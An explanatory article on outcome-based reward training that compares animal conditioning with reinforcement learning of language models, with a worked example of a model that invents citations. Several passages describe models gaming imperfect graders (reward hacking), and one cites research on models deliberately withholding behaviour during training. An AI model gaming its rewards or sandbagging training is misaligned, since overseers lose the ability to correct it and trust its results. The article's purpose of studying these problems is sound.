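# Using outcome-based reward to move learning systems away from their default behaviour

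## Outcome reward and what counts as a default

Outcome-based reward is a method for changing how a learning system behaves. A trainer lets the system act, scores the result, and repeats this until results that score well become common. The learner can be an animal, such as a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, or a language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Psychologists have studied the method in animals since the 1890s. Computer scientists adopted it under the name reinforcement learning, and AI companies now use it as a regular stage in training the models the public talks to.

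A system's default behaviour is whatever it does before the training in question begins. Trainers use reward when they want it to do something else. Reward can move behaviour far from the default, but it cannot produce every behaviour, and sometimes the change fades or causes other, unwanted changes.

### The training loop

Each round starts with a situation, such as a cat in a closed box or a language model with a user's question to answer. The system takes an action, and a grader (a person, a program that checks answers, or another model) scores the outcome. The system then changes a little, so that in the same situation high-scoring actions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

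What changes is the policy, meaning the system's probabilities of acting in each way in each situation. The usual notation is π(a | s), the probability of action a in situation s. A good score is a reward and a bad one a punishment; the mathematics folds both into a single number r, positive or negative. If an attempt takes T steps with a score after each, the sum over the attempt is the return:

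G = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T

The sum matters because early actions change what is possible later. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives this as the reason a learner has to trade immediate reward against delayed reward. A model earns nothing for a step spent searching a library catalogue, but that step may let it earn a point for the answer. An outcome reward scores the result of an attempt, whatever steps led to it. When only the final result counts, every r before the last is zero and the return equals the last score.

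Take a hypothetical case with fixed numbers. A user asks a language model to support a claim with a source, and the model has no way to verify one. In 1 case in 100 the model admits this. In the other 99 it invents a citation, complete with authors, a year and a plausible title. The trainer wants the reverse, 99 admissions and 1 invention. So π(admit | unverifiable request) stands at 0.01 and should become 0.99. If an admission scores 1 and an invention 0, the model starts out with an average score of 0.01. (The trainer does not want a model that pleads ignorance every time. Where a real source is at hand, the model should still cite it.)

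### The law of effect

Thorndike gave the idea its classic form in *Animal Intelligence* (1911). He shut hungry cats in wooden boxes and timed their escapes. In one box, a cat could open the door by pulling a wire loop near the front, whether it clawed the loop, bit it or rubbed against it at the right angle. The reward therefore depended only on the outcome, not on the method. One cat took 160 seconds to escape on its first trial, 15 on its fifth and 7 on its twenty-fourth.

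The law of effect generalises from curves like that one. When an animal makes several responses to a situation, the ones closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation, so they are more likely to recur when the situation does. Discomfort weakens the connection. The greater the satisfaction or discomfort, the more the connection changes.

Thorndike defines a satisfying state of affairs as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep. This test is separate from whether the state strengthens behaviour, so it avoids the circularity of defining reward as whatever strengthens behaviour and then saying that behaviour gets stronger because of reward. Thorndike adds that only observation can settle what satisfies a given animal, and that what satisfies it is not always good for it, as with overeating and drunkenness in people.

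A language model's training program uses the score directly to calculate changes to the model, so nobody has to discover what the model finds satisfying. The trainer instead has to worry about whether the score reflects what they wanted. If it doesn't, the model can earn high scores in ways that defeat the purpose of the training, which researchers call reward hacking.

Animals learn less from an outcome that comes late. Thorndike expected a cat to learn fastest if the door opened one second after the right move, and almost certainly never to learn if it opened after 500 seconds. He held that a delay of even ten or twenty seconds removed most of the effect of an electric shock. Part of the difficulty is what later researchers call credit assignment. *No learning where to go without first knowing where you're coming from* explains in its discussion of the puzzle boxes that success follows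 both useful and useless movements, and the animal has to sort them out. A program that trains a language model keeps a full record of each attempt, so slow grading does it no comparable harm. Credit assignment is still a problem, because one score for a 500-word answer does not identify the sentence that deserved it.

"Strengthening" also has two possible meanings, which *Variability, stability, and the law of effect* (2026) separates. Rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent, almost by definition, and it may also become less varied, though the evidence on this conflicts. The cats show that the form of an act can change a great deal while the act stays frequent. In one box the experimenter opened the door whenever the cat licked itself. The cats learned this, but the licking shrank to a turn of the head and a flick or two of the tongue, and he did not know why. A natural guess is that a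 brief lick still opened the door, so a full one was unnecessary.

None of this requires the cat to understand anything. In Thorndike's account, as the psychologist Hearst describes it, reward strengthens a bond between situation and response, so the animal becomes inclined to make the movement without ever coming to expect the food. Many later psychologists thought this underestimated animals. But it describes close to literally what a reward update does to a language model, since the update shifts the probabilities of its outputs whether or not the model represents anything about the reward.

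### Instrumental and Pavlovian learning

Skinner (1937) credits Thorndike with the first studies of this kind of learning and then asks what the reward depends on. It can depend on a response, as when a rat gets food for pressing a lever and then presses it more often. This is instrumental learning, or learning from the consequences of one's own actions. It is also called operant conditioning, after Skinner's word "operant". He notes that the experimenter cannot produce such a response at will and has to wait for it. He therefore measured how often it occurred rather than how strong each instance was. A rate of lever pressing is much the same sort of quantity as a probability of 0.01 for an honest answer.

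The reward can also depend on a stimulus, regardless of what the animal does, an arrangement Ivan Pavlov made famous. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* describes the basic finding that a neutral cue, after being paired with something like food, comes to trigger a learned response. Lloyd and Dayan (2023), in *Reframing dopamine*, stress that such responses are automatic and appear whether or not they benefit the animal.

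Lewon and Domjan (2026), in *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis*, describe an experiment that illustrates what a default is. A cue predicted food, but if the dog salivated at the cue, the experimenter cancelled the food on that trial. An animal that learned only from consequences would have learned not to salivate, but the dog, Vicki, kept salivating through 800 trials.

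Lewon and Domjan argue that instrumental learning never occurs without Pavlovian learning, because every instrumental procedure happens among cues, and the cues come to predict the reward. This seems right for animals, and it means that a trainer who rewards one response may also be provoking another. Reward training of language models has no obvious counterpart to this effect. The score depends on the response, and the model has no inherited reflex that a cue predicting a good score could trigger.

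### Defaults, inherited and learned

For an animal, the default is mostly innate. Under Thorndike's law of instinct, an animal, apart from learning, responds to any situation according to its inherited nature. A cat new to the box squeezes at the gaps, bites the bars and claws at everything within reach for eight or ten minutes. The law of effect depends on this activity, because the clawing eventually catches the loop. Lloyd and Dayan describe broader tendencies of the same kind: animals approach things that predict food, and freeze at or withdraw from things that predict punishment. These tendencies spare an animal from having to learn what to do in situations that are common or deadly. They also interfere when a trainer rewards behaviour that conflicts with them, and can even displace a trained response that is still being rewarded, which is known as instinctive drift.

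A language model's default behaviour comes from earlier training rather than inheritance. The first and largest stage trains it to predict text and produces a base model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives an example using the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base supplies George W. Bush, then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based charities, and the fact that 2009 began on a Thursday. Tülu 3 405B, which has had further training, names Bush, gives his dates in office, and stops.

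Which of these is "the default" depends on the stage at which the trainer starts. Lambert describes later training as a sequence: first example answers, which teach the model to respond to questions at all, then training on human preferences, then reward for answers that a program can verify. A trainer who starts after the example answers inherits the habits they taught. The starting model is the model as it stands when the reward training under discussion begins, and its behaviour is the default.

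The model that invents citations is a starting model of this kind. It may never have been rewarded for making things up. One plausible explanation is that, in the text it learned to predict, a request for a source is followed by a reference far more often than by an admission that there isn't one. Earlier graders who liked confident answers could have strengthened the habit.

The cats' experience affected their behaviour too. After several boxes, they clawed more and squeezed less when they met a new one. But animals and models store their defaults differently, which affects nearly every comparison between them. A cat's readiness to claw comes from her genes, which training in a box doesn't change, so her kittens will claw just as she did. A model learned its default, which is stored in its weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. Reward training changes those same weights,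 and the model has no separate store that preserves the old behaviour.

No inherited instinct maintains a model's habit of inventing citations, which helps the trainer. But the weights that produce the invented citations also produce the model's arithmetic and its French, so training against the citations can disturb those other abilities. Lambert accordingly describes the reward stage as both making good output more likely and maintaining the general capabilities of the initial model. Unlike an animal trainer, the trainer of a model can save a copy of the weights beforehand and go back to it.

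Earlier training has usually also taken much more processor time than reward training. Lambert reports that reward training for DeepSeek R1, a model well known for its use of reward, took 147,000 hours of processor time, about 5 percent of the 2.8 million hours used to train its base model. He adds that reward training's share has grown since.

### Other ways to change behaviour

Reward is not the only tool for the citation problem, and often not the first to try.

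The trainer could write a few hundred demonstrations, each pairing a request for an unverifiable source with a good answer that admits the difficulty. The model then trains to predict those answers. According to Lambert, training on examples adjusts the model at each token (a word or piece of a word) towards one specific answer, while training on preferences works on whole responses and conveys which is better. The lecture slides *Evaluative Feedback Week #2* make the same distinction between instructive feedback, which names the correct action regardless of what the learner did, and evaluative feedback, which depends entirely on what the learner did. A demonstration can therefore teach an answer that the model would never have produced, while a score can only be given to an answer the model has attempted. However, somebody must be able to write the right answer for a demonstration, and for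 some problems checking an answer is far easier than writing one.

Demonstration is also much more reliable with models than it seemed to Thorndike to be with animals. He found no clear proof that seeing another animal perform an act was enough to connect the act with the situation. Besides the law of effect, he accepted a law of exercise, which holds that repetition alone strengthens a response. Training a model on examples seems closer to the law of exercise than to the law of effect.

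Giving the model an instruction takes even less work. The trainer puts a line before each request, telling the model to say so when it cannot verify a source. This may work well, but it changes the situation s and leaves the policy unchanged, so the 99 inventions return when the trainer removes the line.

Changing the environment can remove the situations in which the model invents citations. With access to a good catalogue, the model can look up sources and verify many citations that it otherwise couldn't. A filter could instead delete every citation that isn't in the catalogue. The user would then no longer see the invented citations, but the model would produce them as often as before.

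Breeding is the oldest of these methods for animals. A breeder changes a population by choosing which individuals reproduce, and no individual has to learn anything. The resemblance to reward is not a coincidence. *Thorndike's Legacy* (Catania, 1999) considers how Darwin's selectionism influenced the law of effect, which applies selection to the responses of one animal within its lifetime. The nearest equivalent to breeding for models would be to train ten versions and keep the one that fabricates least.

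Compared with these, reward provides little information. A score measures how good an attempt was but doesn't show what to do instead. Suppose the model loses a point for each invented citation. A language model can produce an enormous number of answers, so punishing one doesn't promote a particular alternative, as it would if there were only two. Many answers avoid the penalty without being what the trainer wanted. The model could refuse to discuss the claim, refer vaguely to "several studies", or cite a real but irrelevant paper. It has to produce the wanted answer in one of its own attempts before a reward can reinforce it.

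### What the trainer has to settle

A trainer who chooses reward for the citation problem faces these questions, roughly in this order:

1. Which outcome should earn the score, and who or what assigns it?
2. The model admits the problem once in a hundred attempts. How does the trainer get enough admissions to reward?
3. What does a score actually change, in an animal or in a model, and by how much?
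4. How far may training move the model from where it started before other abilities suffer?
5. When do innate responses win out over reward in animals, and does anything similar happen in models?
6. Once the scores are high, has the model stopped inventing sources, or has it found inventions that the grader misses?
7. What else did it learn? It might now disclaim sources that it could perfectly well have checked.
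8. Does the new behaviour survive when the rewards stop, or when somebody trains the model on something else?
9. Which changes lie beyond the reach of reward, however well the trainer handles the rest?

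## Choosing the outcome to reward and how to score it

Trainers can seldom score exactly what they want, so they score a proxy. For the model that invents citations, "no invented citation" is easy to specify, but a flat refusal also satisfies it. A better version requires the model to cite a source when it can verify one and admit when it can't. This is harder to check, because the grader has to know which requests have a real source.

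Mathematics involves a similar choice. Gupta and Joshi (2026) point out in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies of faulty graders, that accepting a right answer reached by bad steps is a grading error only if the trainer cares about valid reasoning and not just the answer.

### Programs, reward models and judges

The cheapest grader is a program that compares a final answer with an answer key, runs code against a set of tests, or checks a proof written in a formal language. It needs no human labels beyond the key or the tests, but it works only when there is something definite to check. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) cites an analysis which found that only 60.3 percent of a collection of maths problems had a single numerical answer that a rule could verify. The share was 45.4 percent for questions drawn from many subjects.

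Programs that check answers by matching them against a reference mostly err by rejecting correct ones, such as "0.5" when the reference is "1/2". According to Gupta and Joshi, at least 99 percent of the maths answers these programs accept are correct, but the programs accept only 86 to 93 percent of correct maths answers and 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. Software tests tend to make the opposite error, passing code that is wrong in ways the tests don't cover. In one audit in the survey, which sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of real software bugs, an attacker found a known-incorrect repair that passed the tests for 28.5 percent of the tasks.

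For the citation problem, the program could look up every reference in a library catalogue, but it would reject a real conference paper that the catalogue lacks. It would also have to recognise admissions by their wording, and would miss any that were phrased unusually.

A reward model can score things that no program can check, such as tone or clarity. People see two answers to the same request and choose the better one, and the reward model learns to predict their choices. Most use the Bradley-Terry formula, which gives each answer a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

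P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, and a lead of 2 points gives 0.88. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, by minimising −log P for each pair. Adding 10 to every score would not change the probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero. In the standard design that Lambert describes, the reward model is a language model with an extra layer that converts its internal state at the last token into a single number. Trainers usually go through the comparisons only once, because more passes lead the model to memorise them.

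The comparisons cost money, and the reward model then has to run on every answer during training. Its errors start with the raters, whose disagreement Ball puts at 30 to 50 percent on subtle comparisons. Raters can also agree and be wrong, which is worse for the citation problem. A rater who doesn't look anything up may well prefer a confident answer with an invented reference to an answer that admits it has none. A reward model fitted to such choices would predict raters' preferences accurately but reward invented references.

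The remaining option is a language model that applies written criteria, often called a judge with a rubric. The rubric here might require that every source named appears in an attached catalogue extract, and that an answer without a source includes a plain statement that the model couldn't verify one. A judge can score open-ended writing without a new set of human comparisons, though each verdict requires running the judge.

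Specific criteria help annotators agree. Ball had five annotators assess 500 outputs. They agreed 63 percent of the time on whether an answer was good medical advice, and 85 percent of the time on whether it recommended only drugs on an approved list and flagged the risks. Ball's company promotes training on written specifications, so the exact figures deserve some caution, but the direction of the effect is plausible.

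Judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On a standard set of maths problems in the survey by Gupta and Joshi, a judge passed 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones, while a rule-based program passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4 percent of right ones. Some judges have approved an answer consisting only of a colon. Even a perfect judge can't make up for a poor rubric. In one experiment with a strong judge, the trained model scored well on the rubric, but other judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4 percent of prompts.

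These tendencies have exceptions. One maths reward model passed only 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what a grader checks and who built it than on its family. Trainers can also combine graders. In one arrangement, a small language model rechecks only the answers that the program rejects. This added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and increased the time per training step by only 6 percent.

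### Scoring the result or the steps

Unlike an outcome reward, a process reward scores the steps of an attempt and adds the scores up. The notation in *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the difference plain:

- Outcome: R = 1 if the final answer is correct, otherwise 0
- Process: R = r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T, with one r for each of T reasoning steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, ran the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of feedback on a language task. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and grade-school maths problems. In the outcome version, the model wrote many solutions and then trained on those that reached the right final answer. In the process version, it trained on step-by-step solutions written by people. At test time the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and either a majority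 vote or a reward model picked one.

They counted wrong final answers. They also had people read solutions with correct final answers and counted how many had at least one faulty step.

| What the model trained on | How the answer was picked | Wrong final answers | Faulty step despite a right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
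| Its own solutions with right answers | Reward model trained on outcomes | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on outcomes | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Its own solutions, chosen by a reward model trained on outcomes | Reward model trained on outcomes | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The two approaches performed similarly on final answers, although the outcome version needed between one and four tokens of human labelling per problem and the process version needed hundreds. The outcome version did much worse on reasoning. One of its solutions has the correct final answer but includes the claim that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

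The last row of the table is surprising because no human judged any steps in that version. Uesato and colleagues found that the scores of the reward model trained only on final answers matched human judgements of the steps 85 percent of the time, but matched the model's own training labels only 77 percent of the time. They suspect that the model could recognise a sound step more easily than it could work out the answer. They also warn that this result may be specific to maths, where bad steps rarely lead to right answers. The step figures are rough. The 12.4 percent becomes 2.1 percent if an error counts only when both raters saw one, and 22.8 percent if one rater is enough.

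*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) supported process feedback more strongly, using harder problems. One fixed model wrote the solutions and was never trained on the rewards, so the study compared only how well different reward models picked out correct solutions. The reward model trained on steps picked correct solutions for 78 percent of the problems in a representative subset of the MATH test, and the team released the 800,000 human step labels used to train it. A review from the same year, *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), put the gain over outcome labels at about 8 percent.

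The two results conflict less than they seem to. Uesato and colleagues had fewer than 10,000 step labels and easier problems, so their step-trained reward model had less to learn from and less room to show an advantage. But a reward model that is good at picking among finished solutions may still work poorly as a training reward, and later papers studied this problem.

*Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) did use the scores for training, on small models and grade-school problems. Accuracy rose from 33.1 percent to 53.8 with outcome reward, 63.7 with process reward, and 57.4 with an even mixture of the two. But a mixture with only a tenth process reward reached 49.3, below outcome reward alone, so adding a little process reward doesn't always help.

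Other results are much less encouraging. Gupta and Joshi describe a small model whose accuracy fell from 71 to 31 percent when a learned step grader supplied the whole reward. In another case they describe, rephrasing the answers removed 43 percent of the gain in score, because the scores had been rewarding style. *VeriGate* (2026) therefore addresses how to add step scores without losing the reliability of a checked final answer. One remedy in the survey is to use the step grader only when every attempt at a problem fails.

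Researchers have also looked for step labels that take less work to produce and are more reliable. *LeanPRM* (2026) describes earlier methods that turn outcomes into step scores by having a model continue from a given step many times and measuring how often the continuations end correctly. LeanPRM instead takes its labels from Lean, a formal proof checker. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses a program instead of a learned grader to check each step against rules fixed in advance.

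The main argument for outcome reward is that it leaves the system free to choose its method. Uesato and colleagues give the example of chip design, where a trainer can reward low power use and small area without knowing how to lay out a chip, and can therefore get layouts that no expert would have suggested. Scoring each step would require an expert and would hold the system to the expert's methods.

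The same freedom allows methods that the trainer would have forbidden. An assistant rewarded for users' overall satisfaction could learn to steer them towards wants that are easy to satisfy. Uesato and colleagues argue that if people instead score each action on its merits, an action gets no reward for its later effect on the ratings. They recommend outcome reward where a reliable and complete measure exists, and process reward elsewhere. With language models, however, a grader reads only the written steps, which may be quite different from the computation inside the network.

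To improve citations, a trainer could reward the model for searching the catalogue before answering. The model would then search every time, even when searching is pointless, and could still invent a source. Rewarding the outcome, a citation to a real paper, lets the model search only when searching helps. It can also lead the model to cite a real but irrelevant paper, unless the grader checks relevance.

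### How grading errors change what gets rewarded

Suppose the grader passes every honest answer and wrongly passes 5 percent of invented citations. That sounds like a good grader. In 1,000 early attempts, though, the model gives 10 honest answers and 990 inventions. The 10 honest answers all earn a point, and so do 49.5 inventions on average. The share of rewards that go to honest answers is:

0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 0.01 / 0.0595 ≈ 17%

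Honest answers are so rare at the start that a grader that wrongly passes 5 percent of invented answers gives five in six early rewards to the behaviour the trainer is trying to remove. For honest answers to get even half of the early rewards, the grader could pass no more than about 1 percent of invented ones. If the model ever reaches an even split between honest and invented answers, the same 5 percent error rate gives honest answers 95 percent of the rewards.

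The 17 percent looks worse than it is, provided the errors fall at random. Any one honest answer earns 1, while any one invention earns 0.05 on average, so training still favours honesty strongly. Researchers summarise this with the quantity

J = 1 − FP − FN

where FP is the share of bad answers that the grader passes (false positives) and FN is the share of good answers that it rejects (false negatives). Here J is 0.95. At 1 the grader is perfect, at 0 its scores carry no information, and below 0 they point the wrong way. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) finds that random errors with J above 0 mostly slow learning down, while more training cannot repair a grader with J at or below 0.

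Some models can tolerate a lot of random error in the reward. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi report, researchers reversed the rewards on 40 percent of the questions, and the model still reached 72.0 percent on a maths test, compared with 75.9 percent with clean rewards. Another model collapsed when 30 percent were reversed. False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J. With J at 0.3, a coding model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 with a clean grader.

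The grader's errors do more harm if the 5 percent of inventions it passes have something in common. Suppose it passes every invention that names a real journal, and 5 percent of inventions do. Those answers always earn a full point, as honest ones do, so the scores don't favour honesty over them. They are also five times as common as honest answers. The average error rate is still 5 percent, but the model can learn to trigger the error by naming real journals, which is one route to reward hacking.

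An experiment in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) shows that a checker's average error rate can be a poor guide to the quality of the models it trains. The researchers trained models on arithmetic with a checker that accepted answers within some distance of the right one. They then removed half of that range, so that the checker accepted only wrong answers that were too high, or only those that were too low, along with the right one. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first but produced worse models, apparently because it kept pushing their answers in one direction.

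If a trainer knows the error rates, arithmetic can undo some of the damage. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, derive a corrected score:

corrected score = (observed score − FP) / (1 − FP − FN)

With the citation grader, the corrected score for a pass is (1 − 0.05)/0.95 = 1, and for a fail it is (0 − 0.05)/0.95 ≈ −0.053. An invented citation passes 5 times in 100, so its corrected scores average 0. If the grader makes both kinds of error, with a false-positive rate of 0.1 and a false-negative rate of 0.2, a pass becomes 1.29 and a fail −0.14. Good answers then average 1 and bad ones 0. When J is small, dividing by it makes the corrected scores swing widely and training becomes unstable.

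Their other method needs only FN. It gives each passed answer a weight of FN and each failed answer a weight of FN − 1, and changes the answer's probability accordingly. The citation grader's FN is 0, so passed answers get a weight of 0 and failed answers −1, and the model learns only from the failures. This makes sense because only a failed answer is certain to be an invention.

Cai and colleagues estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending a random sample of a program's rejections to a small language model for review. Across four models, this correction raised average accuracy on six maths tests by 1.4 to 2.4 points over the uncorrected program. The method also worked despite a poor estimate of the false-negative rate, whereas the division formula did badly when its rates were set too high.

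The division formula can lose its effect during training. Many training methods compare each answer with others to the same request and rescale the differences, which cancels any correction that only shifts and stretches the scores. A trainer therefore has to apply the correction after this step.

More seriously, both formulas assume that errors are random among good answers and among bad ones. They still worked in an artificial test where the error rate depended on formatting. But Gupta and Joshi report that the method based on FN failed when the answer key contained the model's own characteristic mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied, and that nobody has tested either method on errors that a model can learn to trigger. The trainer therefore has to fix the grader that always passes real journal names, rather than rely on either formula to correct for it.

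### Reward and punishment

A trainer could also use punishment, leaving the score for honest answers unchanged and subtracting a point for each fabrication. *Concerns About ABA-Based Intervention* explains that behaviour analysts define punishment by its effect, as an event that follows a response and makes similar responses less likely. The term does not imply pain or retribution, as it can in everyday speech. Telling a driver who takes up two parking spaces "That's inconsiderate" is punishment if the driver stops doing it as a result.

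Azrin and Holz reviewed the early animal experiments in their 1966 chapter *Punishment* and concluded that punishment suppresses a response best when it is intense from the start, immediately follows the response, and leaves the animal another way to get the reward. Later evidence largely supports this. In *Behavioral and neurobiological mechanisms of punishment*, Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel, Killcross and McNally (2018) report that animals can notice a very weak shock without changing their behaviour. Mild and moderate shocks suppress the behaviour partly, sometimes with an effect that fades over time, and severe shocks can suppress it completely and permanently. Raising the intensity gradually weakens the effect because the animal gets used to the shocks.

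Delay also weakens punishment. In *Delay of punishment highlights differential vulnerability to developing addiction-like behavior*, rats tolerated stronger shocks for sweet food when the shocks came later. The rats differed considerably, and those that resisted immediate punishment also discounted delayed punishment more steeply.

Milder punishment often suppresses a response without erasing it. Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues note that punished behaviour often returns quickly once the punishment stops. If food still follows each lever press, the animal has good reason to start pressing again.

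Punishment also produces fear, a Pavlovian response to the cues around the shock that suppresses other behaviour as well. To separate the two effects, experimenters let rats earn food from two levers and punish presses on only one. In *Punishment insensitivity emerges from impaired contingency detection*, rats with no earlier preference pressed the punished lever less from the first session, and also generally came to fear a cue that predicted shock. Other side effects can outlast the punishment. In *Checking responses of goal- and sign-trackers are differentially affected by threat*, rats shocked for wrong responses checked more before responding. Most went back to normal when the shocks stopped, but the sign-trackers, rats strongly attracted to cues for food, kept up the extra checking.

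An animal that is shocked for pressing a lever can avoid the shock by grooming, exploring or sitting still. These all work equally well, so the punishment suppresses pressing without establishing any particular behaviour in its place. This explains why, as Jean-Richard-Dit-Bressel and colleagues report, rats suppress a punished response more steadily when they can earn the reward some other way.

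The arithmetic is similar for a language model. A negative score lowers an answer's probability, and because probabilities add up to 1, other answers must gain the same amount. If they gain in proportion to their current share, 99 percent of the freed probability goes to other invented answers and about 1 percent to honest ones. In practice, the score may also lower the probability of similar invented answers, since the same weights produce them, in which case the freed probability goes to answers the grader doesn't penalize.

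Under methods that compare an answer's score with the average for its group, only the differences between scores affect training. Suppose the model gives one honest answer and three made-up ones. Scores of 1, 0, 0 and 0 average 0.25, which leaves the honest answer at +0.75 and each made-up answer at −0.25. Scores of 0, −1, −1 and −1 average −0.75 and leave the same differences. The model therefore changes in the same way whether the trainer rewards the honest answer or punishes the made-up ones, whereas a rat would notice the difference between losing a food pellet and getting a shock.

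The spacing between scores matters, at least when the model is unsure. Suppose a correct citation scores 1, an admission 0, and a wrong citation −c. Citing scores higher on average than admitting only if the model's chance of being right exceeds c / (1 + c). With c at 1, the model should cite when it is more than 50 percent sure, and with c at 9, only when it is more than 90 percent sure. With no penalty, it should always guess. A trainer who wants admissions therefore has to score a wrong citation below an admission, but a very large penalty will discourage correct citations as well.

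Negative scores can also have side effects in models. Ball describes a finding about one common training method, which averages the penalty over the tokens in an answer. A longer wrong answer gets a smaller penalty per token, so the model drifts towards longer answers whether or not the extra words help.

### Checking a grader before training

The most informative test of a grader uses the starting model's own answers. The trainer samples some, has careful people label them, and compares their labels with the grader's verdicts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends reporting the share of bad answers that the grader accepts separately from the share of good answers that it rejects. Overall accuracy would be nearly useless here, because a grader that rejected everything would judge 99 percent of the model's early answers correctly.

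Because good answers are rare, it is also hard to measure how often the grader rejects them. A sample of 1,000 attempts contains about 10 honest ones. Even if the grader accepts all 10, its true rejection rate for honest answers could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence. The trainer can write more honest answers by hand, in varied wordings. If the grader accepts all 300 of a larger set, the upper limit falls to about 1 percent. The trainer can then calculate J from the two rates, which *Rate or Fate?* advises doing early.

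The trainer should then check what the errors have in common. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) measures where a set of software tests passes incorrect code, task by task, before training begins. The errors can be concentrated in a few sets of tests. Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst sets in one collection removed about half of the wrongly rewarded answers.

It is worth writing some test cases for the grader, because the starting model may not produce them yet. For citations, the grader should give no point for an empty answer, a lone punctuation mark, a fluent opening with nothing after it, an invented paper in a real journal, a real paper on another subject, or a vague reference to the literature. It should give the point for a real citation in an unusual format, and for an admission phrased in a way that the trainer didn't think of. A grader that passes all these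 tests may still fail on other cases.

The answer key and the code that extracts answers for grading also need checking. When one group in the survey collected a model's answers that had been marked wrong, 16.4 percent turned out to be correct. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) lists the extraction code among the first things to inspect when every reward is zero, since a model can appear to fail completely when the code is reading the wrong line.

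Finally, the trainer should reserve a slower, more trustworthy grader, such as a librarian who looks up each source, to check a sample of answers throughout training. The regular grader's error rates, measured at the start, can go out of date. Outside reward training, one grader in the survey rejected 68 percent of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17 percent from a stronger one.

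## Getting the wanted behaviour to occur so that it can be rewarded

Reward acts only on behaviour the system produces. If a model invents a citation in all 16 of its answers to the same request, every answer scores 0, and a training method that compares their scores has no difference to learn from.

At the starting rate of 1 honest answer in 100, the chance that a batch of 16 contains at least one is

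1 − 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 15%

so the trainer gets a useful batch about once in seven. At a starting rate of 1 in 10,000 the chance would be 0.16 percent, or one batch in 625. A training run that works in the first case would look broken in the second, with the same grader and the same scores.

### Measuring the starting rate

Before training an animal, the experimenter takes a baseline by counting how often the response occurs during a fixed time in the training situation without reward. The effect of reward is later measured as a change from that count. The baseline also shows whether the experimenter can simply wait for the response to occur and then reward it. A rat exploring a box will probably press a lever eventually, but it is very unlikely to carry a marble across the floor and drop it down a tube.

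To estimate how often a model answers honestly, the trainer samples many answers to each of a set of requests and counts the honest ones. If 1,000 attempts contain no honest answer, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. A model that answers honestly once in 10,000 attempts would produce no honest answer in 1,000 attempts about 90 percent of the time, so a sample of that size can't show whether honest answers are rare or absent.

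The average rate can also mislead. A model that answers honestly 1 percent of the time on every request has the same average as one that always answers honestly on one request in a hundred and never on the rest. In the second case, only 1 percent of batches contain honest answers, and those batches contain no invented answers to compare them with.

Researchers therefore often measure pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled attempts at a given problem succeeds, and then average over problems. Trying k attempts once per problem would give a very noisy figure. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, use the standard estimator, which takes a larger sample of n attempts, counts the c successes, and computes

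pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible selections of k attempts that contain no success. With 1 honest answer in 100 attempts and k at 16, it is 84/100, which gives an estimate of 16 percent. Another 100 attempts might contain no honest answer, for an estimate of 0, or two, for an estimate of 30 percent. Over many such samples the estimates average out at the true 15 percent. Putting the measured rate straight into 1 − (1 − rate)ᵏ would give a figure that is slightly too low on average.

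All this assumes that the model's attempts reflect what it can do. A sufficiently capable model might instead withhold the behaviour that training would reinforce. *Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a risk for reward training.

### Shaping

Skinner's way round a starting rate near zero was shaping, which means rewarding successive approximations to a behaviour that does not yet occur. To get a rat to press a lever that it ignores, a trainer would go through something like these steps:

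1. Pair a click with food until the rat goes to the food tray whenever it hears the click.
2. Click and feed whenever the rat turns towards the lever.
3. Once it turns often, stop rewarding turns and reward only steps towards the lever.
4. Once it approaches often, reward only touches.
5. Once it touches often, reward only touches that push the lever down.

Rewarding each stage of a behaviour in turn saves a lot of time. Suppose an untrained rat turns to the lever in 1 movement in 10, approaches it after 1 turn in 10, touches it on 1 approach in 10, and presses it on 1 touch in 10. A trainer who waits for a full press should expect to wait 10,000 movements. A trainer who makes each stage frequent before requiring the next waits about 10 movements for the first example of each stage, plus however long it takes to establish that stage.

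Withholding reward from the old approximation also helps to produce the new one. Pryor and Chase (2014), in *Training for Variable and Innovative Behavior*, cite many experiments in which behaviour became more varied when reward became scarcer. Most of the skill in shaping is judging how far to raise the requirement at each step, because if the trainer raises it too far, the animal earns nothing and may give up.

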